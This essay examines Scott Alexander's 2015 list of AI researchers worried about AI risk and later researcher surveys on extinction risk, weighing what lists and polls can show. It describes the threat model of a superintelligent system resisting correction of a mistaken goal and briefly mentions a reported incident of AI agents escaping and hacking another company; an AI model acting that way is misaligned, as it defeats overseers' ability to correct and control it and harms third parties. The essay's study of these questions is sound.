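# Scott Alexander's "AI Researchers on AI Risk" and the argument from expert concern

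## The 2015 post, the claim it answered and its list of researchers

In May 2015 Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Several magazines and blogs had claimed that year that famous outsiders feared AI while the people who built it did not. To answer them, Alexander named twelve prominent computer scientists, ten of them then living, who had written or spoken about machines overtaking human intelligence. His post is an early case of the argument from expert concern, the argument that AI risk deserves serious attention because people with expertise in AI take it seriously.

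People who use this argument may mean that some leading experts are concerned, that many are, or that their concern is good evidence of danger. Each claim needs its own support, and a list of names is enough only for the first.

### What "AI risk" meant in 2015

The phrase referred mostly to machines that did not exist yet. Alexander expected informed readers to know *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Brundage (2015) reviewed in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. The worry is roughly that programmers will give a system a goal that differs somewhat from what they want, because human values are hard to specify. In a weak system the mismatch is a nuisance that people fix. A system more capable than its makers would pursue the mistaken goal effectively, and it would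 have a reason to stop them from correcting it, since the correction would interfere with that goal.

Many of those who were worried also argued that AI could advance quickly. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most or all of what people can do, could also do AI research and so design its own successor. The step from human level to superintelligence might then be short, which would leave little time to correct mistakes. This scenario is known as a "hard takeoff". The feared result is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, and the risk of either is called existential risk. The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious or hating anyone.

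Few people worked on the problem. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had just given $10 million to a third, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers.

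### The claim Alexander answered

Alexander says that his opponents' objection changed over time. When he began discussing AI risk around 2007, the usual response was to come back when someone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Then Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking said they were worried. Bill Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as VentureBeat reported in *Bill Gates says humanity should fear robots*. None of these men did AI research, so the objection became that some academics and businesspeople might believe in the risk, but never "real experts in the field".

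He cites three articles as examples. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) interviewed Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious. It chose them for their work in machine learning, without regard to their published opinions, and concluded that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

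In February the news site Fusion interviewed Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. The interview is now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he saw no way for existing software to "turn evil". He compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars, saying that it might matter in hundreds or thousands of years but that nobody could do anything useful about it now.

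Alexander was responding most immediately to *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a guest post on Marginal Revolution by Ramez Naam, a technologist who had managed AI researchers. Naam quoted LeCun, Ng, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Michael Littman of Brown University. All four dismissed the risks, and Naam mentioned nobody who disagreed with them. Alexander called this cherry-picking and said that all the other stories quoted the same few people. That is a little unfair to Fusion, whose reporter added that Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, was less optimistic than Ng.

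Several of these quotations also don't address the worried researchers' concern, which was about machines that competently pursue the wrong goal. Ng spoke about sentience, Littman about computers "suddenly waking up", and Etzioni about machines that would acquire a will of their own. Alexander points out this mismatch in Etzioni's case, and it weakens the quotations as evidence that experts had weighed the argument and rejected it.

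Sceptics made a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. The online Popular Science article said without qualification that real researchers "are not worried". A piece in the magazine's March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, said that "few" of those who work in AI are particularly worried. Alexander's reply works better against the stronger version, because naming a handful of worried researchers is enough to refute it but doesn't show that more than a few are worried.

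### The list

To qualify for Alexander's list, a researcher had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company. The researcher also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the supposed moment when machines become more intelligent than people and begin to improve themselves. Alexander thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, organisations that work on the danger, for help and suggestions with the post.

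The "and/or" allows the list to include people who expected superintelligence soon but did not fear it. The table sorts the twelve researchers by what Alexander's quotations support. "Early arrival" means the quotation places human-level AI or superintelligence within decades, or at least within this century.

| Researcher | Known for | Gist of the quoted words | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; co-author of the classic AI textbook | Capable systems with misaligned values could cause "species-ending problems" | Danger |
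| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Self-improving machines are an "incredibly dangerous scenario", possibly within a couple of decades | Both |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, formerly Carnegie Mellon | Human level by 2040, beyond it by 2050; robots are our heirs | Early arrival |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Human level in the mid-2020s; careful preparation might avert disaster | Both |
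| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois | Advanced systems will have basic drives that people must understand; this may matter "soon" | Danger |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | A fast step to superintelligence, which is an existential threat and an opportunity | Danger |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | A "technological explosion" is possible this century; the value of a single life may drop | Early arrival |
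| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano; neural networks | Intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends hold; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Both |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; reinforcement learning | Significant chance of human-level AI in our lifetimes; it "will not be under our control" | Both |
| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London; robot vision | Superhuman AI perhaps in 20–30 years; he is not among the "super-optimistic" | Early arrival |
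| Alan Turing | Founder of computer science, died 1954 | Once machines can think, expect them "to take control" | Danger |
| I. J. Good | Turing's wartime colleague, died 2009 | A machine that designs better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" | Neither, as quoted |

Some of these judgments are close. Hutter's remark about the value of a life could count as a warning, and Schmidhuber's "seem reasonable" is weak support for the claim of danger. Alexander quotes a sentence from Good without its ending. In Good's 1965 paper, the sentence ends with the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, which is the part about risk.

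On this sorting, seven of the ten living researchers said something that points to danger. Moravec is clearly not one of them. According to the publisher's description that Alexander quotes, Moravec "embraces" a future in which machines rule, and regards them as humanity's evolutionary descendants. His view is good evidence that a serious roboticist expected machines to supersede humans, but no evidence that he was worried about it. The wording for Shanahan also comes from a book blurb, and Alexander took the phrase "incredibly dangerous scenario" from a newspaper's report of McAllester's views.

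The views of the researchers on the list have since diverged. Legg has kept both parts of his position. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and he also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement that year. Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* in 2023 that the rise of AI was inevitable and that people should not fear it. Sutton took a view close to Moravec's in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", arguing that AI will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Bengio, by contrast, has become more concerned. In March 2015 he told *Popular Science* that what worried people in his field was "the fear-mongering". He later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, and by October 2026 LeCun was the only one of the three not deeply concerned, as Forlini (2026) noted in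 *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Did the sceptics and the believers agree?

In the second half of the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander played down the conflict that his list might suggest. He found that sceptics kept saying that nobody is anywhere near human-level AI or can see an obvious path to it, and that anyone who demands a ban on AI research is an idiot. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. By his account, both sides wanted a couple of bright people to begin preliminary work and neither wanted panic or a ban, but they disagreed about when to start preparing. For estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, he relied on a 2014 poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, and he noted that Bostrom expected it later than the researchers in the poll did.

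His best evidence came from two well-known sceptics. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", design precautions and set up ethics panels like those that preceded genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab, had told National Public Radio that the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort to be proactive" even if such scenarios were unlikely. The Future of Life Institute took up this half of the post within days. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summarised it as agreement among AI researchers that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good, which is a broader claim than Alexander's few quotations can support.

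Horvitz also said, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*, that he fundamentally did not expect people to lose control of AI, because they would be "very proactive" in how they used it. His position is consistent, since a person can think a disaster is improbable and still take precautions against it.

The supposed agreement on dates is harder to accept. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, while Legg spoke of the mid-2020s. Both could say in 2015 that human-level AI was not close, but when to prepare for it depends a good deal on when it will arrive. A research programme that makes sense on Legg's dates looks absurd on Ng's, and Ng's joke about Mars was an argument for not starting at all.

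LeCun's later statements support half of what Alexander took from him. He has always rated the danger as remote. In a Facebook post that Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, reproduced on his site, LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would take "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He has also continued to recommend design precautions. In 2025 he called for AI with built-in guardrails, including subservience to humans, as The Decoder reported in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that with proper safety standards AI development was safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

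LeCun is no longer willing to treat a takeover as something "we still need to think about". In 2023 he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", in Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. By May 2026 he was calling extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments for the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

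LeCun and the believers could both endorse "precautions" in 2015 because the word meant different things to them. LeCun sees safety as part of competent engineering, which people will add as they build AI, just as they did with aircraft. Bostrom and Russell see controlling a system smarter than its makers as an unsolved research problem, where the first failure might leave no chance to try again. Alexander partly concedes this near the end of the post, where he says that the serious differences seem to depend on whether a hard takeoff is possible. Both sides also opposed bans in 2015, but that agreement did not last.

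### What a list can establish

A single counterexample is enough to refute the statement "no real expert worries." Alexander supplied several, though Russell alone would have been enough. How he found them doesn't affect that refutation, but it matters a great deal for the claim that many experts worry, because a search for concerned researchers will find them whether or not they are typical. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it occurs when the people heard from are not a fair sample of the group they are taken to represent.

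A list of worried researchers is weak evidence of how common worry is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 2,000 of them are eminent enough to meet criteria like Alexander's, and worry is equally common at every rank. If 1% of the field is worried, there are 20 eminent worriers. If 50% is worried, there are 1,000. A blogger could find ten names in either case, and a reader who sees only those names can't tell which case is true. The reader can conclude only that at least ten people in 10,000, or 0.1%, are worried. An opponent could also easily fill a rival list, from 1,980 unworried eminent researchers in the first case or 1,000 in the second. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to ask a random sample of researchers. In a sample of 100, about one would be worried in the first case and about fifty in the second.

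Alexander's entry for McAllester mentions, as a sign of his standing, that he chaired a group on long-term control at a 2009 panel on AI futures of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusions, which reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. A list of the panel's distinguished members would therefore record McAllester's worry but omit the skepticism of the panel as a whole.

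Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, made the same distinction two years after Alexander's post. Grace (2017) wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotations can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but that she could not get a clear view of the distribution of opinion without knowing how many names there are in total and what decides whose words are published. A later collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most Leading AI Experts Believe That Advanced AI Could Be Extremely Dangerous to Humanity*, concludes from quotations that serious concern "appears to be the dominant perspective among experts". That may be true, but quotations cannot show it. In October 2026, a list for the other side could still start with LeCun and Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, a pioneer of machine learning who called superintelligence "a science-fiction term"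 in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

Rival lists may still carry some information. A writer at Econlib compared them with the long lists of economists on either side of the minimum wage debate, and argued that such a split means the profession does not know the answer. If AI researchers are equally in the dark about an existential threat, the writer argued, that is itself a reason to be "very worried". This argument does not require a majority, but it does require the people on both lists to be competent on this question, which is open to doubt. Yampolskiy points out that most AI researchers do not study safety, and that an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. Alexander came close to the same view when he complained that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject showed little sign of understanding the technical work on it. That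 complaint helps him explain away Ng and Etzioni, but it also makes an AI professor's worry weaker evidence.

### Biased insiders and ignorant outsiders

The post drew 517 comments, one of which addressed whether expert concern is evidence. A commenter called Harald K observed that a surprising number of astrophysicists believe in microbial life on Mars, present or past, and suggested that people who are hopeful about such things are more likely to enter the field. In the same way, he argued, people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to become AI researchers. If he is right, even a perfect survey of the whole profession would be skewed by who chose to enter it.

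The objection applies more strongly to some entries in the table than to others. Enthusiasm for powerful AI draws people into the field, which is a reason to discount Moravec's dates or Davison's. There is much less reason to discount Russell's alarm, because a person who expects the technology to be ruinous has some motive to choose other work. Yampolskiy argues that researchers whose careers and stock options depend on AI will tend to dismiss its dangers. LeCun sees the opposite incentive among the companies' chief executives, who he told Axios have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

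Alexander replied to Harald K on 22 May that he did not mind people distrusting AI researchers' warnings because researchers are biased, as long as the same people did not also distrust outsiders' warnings because outsiders are ignorant. Anyone who says both, he wrote, has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

Another commenter, Steve Johnson, answered that one can consistently say both, because the two groups could well be untrustworthy for different reasons. He also denied that AI experts exist in the relevant sense. He argued that nobody has a good definition of intelligence, so nobody can be an expert on what much more of it would do.

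Johnson is right that insiders can be biased while outsiders are ignorant, and Alexander's reply does not show otherwise. But Alexander does identify a selective use of insiders' testimony. The journalists he was answering had told their readers to ignore Hawking and listen to Ng and LeCun, because those two build the systems. Someone who holds Johnson's view cannot say that, because if insiders' testimony is worthless, the reassurance from Ng and LeCun is as worthless as the warnings from Russell and Legg. That leaves only the argument about machines and their goals to examine.

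## Early polls of AI researchers and the 2016 dispute over them

In 1972, decades before Alexander's list, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking them, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016) recovered this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* while preparing the poll that Alexander would cite.

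### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The two Oxford philosophers sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They expected the phrase "human-level intelligence" to provoke resistance, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine. They also gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

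| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of "extremely bad" | Mean chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% | 19% |
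| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% | 31% |

The overall median for a 90% chance was 2075, excluding the 28 people who ticked "never". Counting them would have made the median later.

The 31% in the last column is an average probability, so it is a poor measure of how many people were worried. The average would be the same if every respondent gave 31%, or if 31% of them were certain of a bad outcome and the rest ruled it out. Alexander confused a probability with a share of respondents when he wrote on Slate Star Codex in 2015 that "75%" believed superintelligence would follow within thirty years of human-level AI. In the poll, 75% was the median respondent's probability that it would.

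Alexander warned his readers that people who take human-level AI seriously might be more likely to respond. This would be non-response bias, where people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

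To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed them by personal email, and three then responded. The dates these three predicted were, if anything, early, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, though they admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. They did not compare views on danger.

The choice of whom to ask probably matters more. Two-thirds of the responses came from the first two groups in the table, whose members had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The other two groups, made up of more conventional AI researchers, gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 6% to 8%, less than half the overall figure. Those estimates are not negligible, but they come from only 55 people.

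### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni, one of the sceptics Naam had quoted in 2015, ran a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. There was one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, or 41%:

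| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | None |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he offered his own survey as a better one. It was better in some ways, since the fellows were eminent, nobody had recruited them at a futurist conference, and a larger share of them replied than of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors. Etzioni added the last two rows together and found that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come or was more than 25 years off, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that few experts saw a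 threat.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known worriers in the field as unworried. The same reasoning would count Bostrom as unworried, since he thought the dates in his own poll were too early. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody dismisses climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

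They are right about this, and the point applies to every poll of this kind. A person can expect superintelligence soon and think it will be safe, or expect it late and think safety work must start now. How worrying the date is depends on how long preparation will take. If superintelligence is 40 years away and people need five years to learn how to control it, they can wait, but if they need 50, they are already late. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not how long preparation would take or how bad the result would be if people were not ready.

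Even as a question about dates, it was imprecise, because "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 500. Carmichael (2016), who interviewed Etzioni, writes in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many of the fellows would have chosen "several centuries" if that had been an option. For those fellows, the case for waiting is much stronger than for someone who had 30 years in mind.

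Dafoe and Russell's positive evidence is weaker than their criticism. They wrote that Bostrom had asked the people who should really know, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who responded saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or worse. Only 29 of these authors responded, and "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment. The result refutes the claim that few leading researchers saw any danger, at least among those who replied, but it doesn't show that most of them feared extinction.

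In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed that scientists should assess the risk with data, and he called his own data "unique". He did not address the objection that his question was about something else. He had told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years, a view close to Russell's. Etzioni remains a sceptic. In *Etzioni on AI* (2026), he describes a debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark. They disagreed over whether OpenAI's escaped agents were a case of rogue AI or of human error, but both thought that companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

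### The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, including Dafoe, had already run a better survey when Etzioni and his critics were arguing, but its results had not yet appeared. In May and June 2016, they wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. They received 352 responses, a rate of 21%, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has since repeated.

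The survey's design addressed some of the complaints about Müller and Bostrom's poll. Grace and colleagues chose whom to invite based on publication at a mainstream conference, and the invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views had no special reason to reply. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small demographic differences, although respondents had fewer citations and about two and a half fewer years in the field. They acknowledged that this comparison could not rule out a difference in opinions.

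The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median answer was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At least half the respondents therefore gave a 5% or higher chance to an outcome comparable to human extinction. A list of names could not show how common this view was. The survey is much better evidence than Alexander had in 2015 that many researchers, not just some leading ones, took the danger seriously.

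The survey also quoted a short excerpt from Russell's argument about machines with mistaken goals, which compared the result to King Midas's wish: "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It asked the researchers whether the argument pointed at an important problem. In response, 11% said it was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% rated it one step higher, and 5% put it among the most important problems in the field. In total, 70% considered it at least moderately important.

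In the next question, respondents rated how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Of these respondents, 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable, and 8% said more.

### One question, two dates

Alexander discussed the survey on Slate Star Codex in June 2017, disclosing that Grace was his girlfriend. He began with the forecast dates, which he thought mainly showed that researchers were "really unsure". Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Others answered questions about particular jobs and then estimated when machines could take over all occupations. Their forecast was 122 years, or about 2138.

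The second date should not be later than the first, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. The 77-year gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. There was a smaller framing effect within the first question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

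In a later essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggested that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Someone who builds vision software or robot arms may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. Grace and colleagues found that researchers' forecasts did not vary with citations or seniority, but did vary with where they had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74.

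By November 2026, even the earliest 50% date in these polls, 2040, looked late. Croxton (2026) reported that month, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, only the six of 80 AAAI fellows who chose 10 to 25 years will have been right.

### Why researchers granted the danger but gave it low priority

Alexander was most puzzled that researchers accepted so much of the argument but gave the problem so little priority. He wrote that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% accepted Russell's point. By his rough calculation, if these opinions were independent, 14% of researchers (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) would hold all three. Yet only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and 1.4% thought it "much more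 valuable" to work on than other problems.

The 14% is probably too high. Alexander took his first number from a curve that averages everyone's forecasts, and a few people who expect AI very soon can make such a curve rise earlier. The simple medians AI Impacts published are later, with a 10% chance after 15 years on one wording of the question and a 1% chance after ten years on the other. But a smaller number doesn't resolve the puzzle, since a 5% chance of extinction seems to deserve attention at almost any date.

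The most natural explanation is timing, which Alexander offered as the charitable one. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2061 can believe that the problem is real and that people will solve it more easily in 2050, when they know what the machines look like. This is a milder form of Ng's argument about Mars, and it works only if there will be enough warning.

The wording also explains some of the gap. For the question about value, respondents had to compare the problem with other problems in AI, and most researchers presumably think well of the problem they chose to work on. When asked instead how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 47% wanted more than at present and only 11% wanted less. But that question defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making algorithms easier to interpret, which a person might support without thinking about extinction.

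Russell's excerpt also does not mention extinction. It says that the machine's solution "may be highly undesirable", and Alexander noticed how unthreatening it sounded. An engineer who has watched a program exploit a badly written objective could agree with every line and still consider the problem an ordinary bug, so the 70% does not measure how many researchers feared a catastrophe.

The 5% may not be a reliable estimate. Grace thought it especially notable that a group of scientists gave such odds to their own project, but she added that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". People who have to divide 100 points among five outcomes may give the worst one a few points simply because zero seems too confident. Someone who arrived at 5% that way would have little reason to change research topics.

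Alexander's less charitable explanation was that people often accept an argument but don't act on it, because that would be a lot of work and make them look weird. The survey cannot test this. Many researchers may instead not have read much about the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity could explain their lower concern, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety.

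## Large surveys since 2022 and what they measure

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, with 738 researchers, and on a much larger scale in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon", but none had appeared by December 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest.

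### What researchers answered about extinction

The 2023 survey repeated the 2016 question about five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three further questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
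|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. On the other three questions, 41% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

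The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost the same as in the second row of the table, and four of the ten would have given at least 10%. The median depends only on the middle of the group, so it would stay at 5% if the most worried person answered 100% instead of 80%. The mean gives every estimate equal weight, so it depends heavily on a few people, who may be careless or deeply convinced.

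In the last row of the table, respondents rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI overall, as they had in 2022. That can't be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the answers, perhaps because a specific mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

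A researcher who gives extinction a 5% or 10% chance may still be optimistic about AI overall. In the five-outcome question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In total, 58% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 5% chance, and most of that group were net optimists. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

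OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 forecast for when they could do every occupation was much later, 2116, so the framing effect found in 2016 was still present. Respondents did not become more afraid as the forecast dates moved closer. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the answers about extinction barely changed.

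The share of researchers who called the problem in Russell's argument about machines with mistaken goals very important, or one of the most important in the field, rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 47% to 70%.

### Who answered and who refused

Surveys with invitation lists this long typically get a response rate of about 10%, so 15% is respectable. But the views of the other 85% are unknown, so non-response bias could be large. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part, as Dreyfus had with Müller and Bostrom's survey.

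Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Few people can have quit in protest, since 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Her best evidence concerns respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, and they are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because of a subject they had barely considered.

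That deals well with the overeager worriers, but not with sceptics who refuse on purpose. Grace knows of a few such refusals. In 2024 she asked people who declined why they had done so. Twelve answered, and two of them mentioned feared effects of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. She guesses that people's opinions might explain something like 10% of refusals, and thinks even that unlikely.

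The median would still be 5% if a tenth of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered 0% and the rest resembled the people who replied. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%. If a sixth were sceptics, that share would drop just below half and the median would fall below 5%. A sixth is the proportion among Grace's twelve, though twelve people are too few to prove anything.

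Whatever the non-respondents think, about 1,000 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, roughly a hundred times the number of living researchers on Alexander's list. This supports the claim that many experts are concerned if "many" means a large number, but whether they are a large share of the field depends on the views of those who didn't reply.

Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. Some of them could not remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines. Their answers make the 5% look more representative of the field, but less like the product of expertise.

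### Whether 5% means 5%

Grace suspected in 2017 that researchers might be misusing small probabilities. An experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, gave that suspicion some support. College graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower than estimates given in response to the usual question. A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

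Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it's unlikely that they all meant something tiny. And if thinking about other rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

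The first two points are good. The third is weaker, because people who think a lot about AI are also more likely to fear it. The experiment has a problem too. Its lightning-strike example suggests to respondents that the right answer is tiny, just as a percentage scale may suggest that it is at least 1%. Nobody has shown which format comes closer to what people believe, or whether AI researchers would react as the graduates did. Until someone does, the 5% is better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than of how large they think it is.

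Grace largely accepts another criticism, that her questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. She combined them because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's story. She concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that "there is some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about things other than extinction. Both outcomes count as existential risk, so the survey does measure concern about existential risk, but the press reported only the risk of extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

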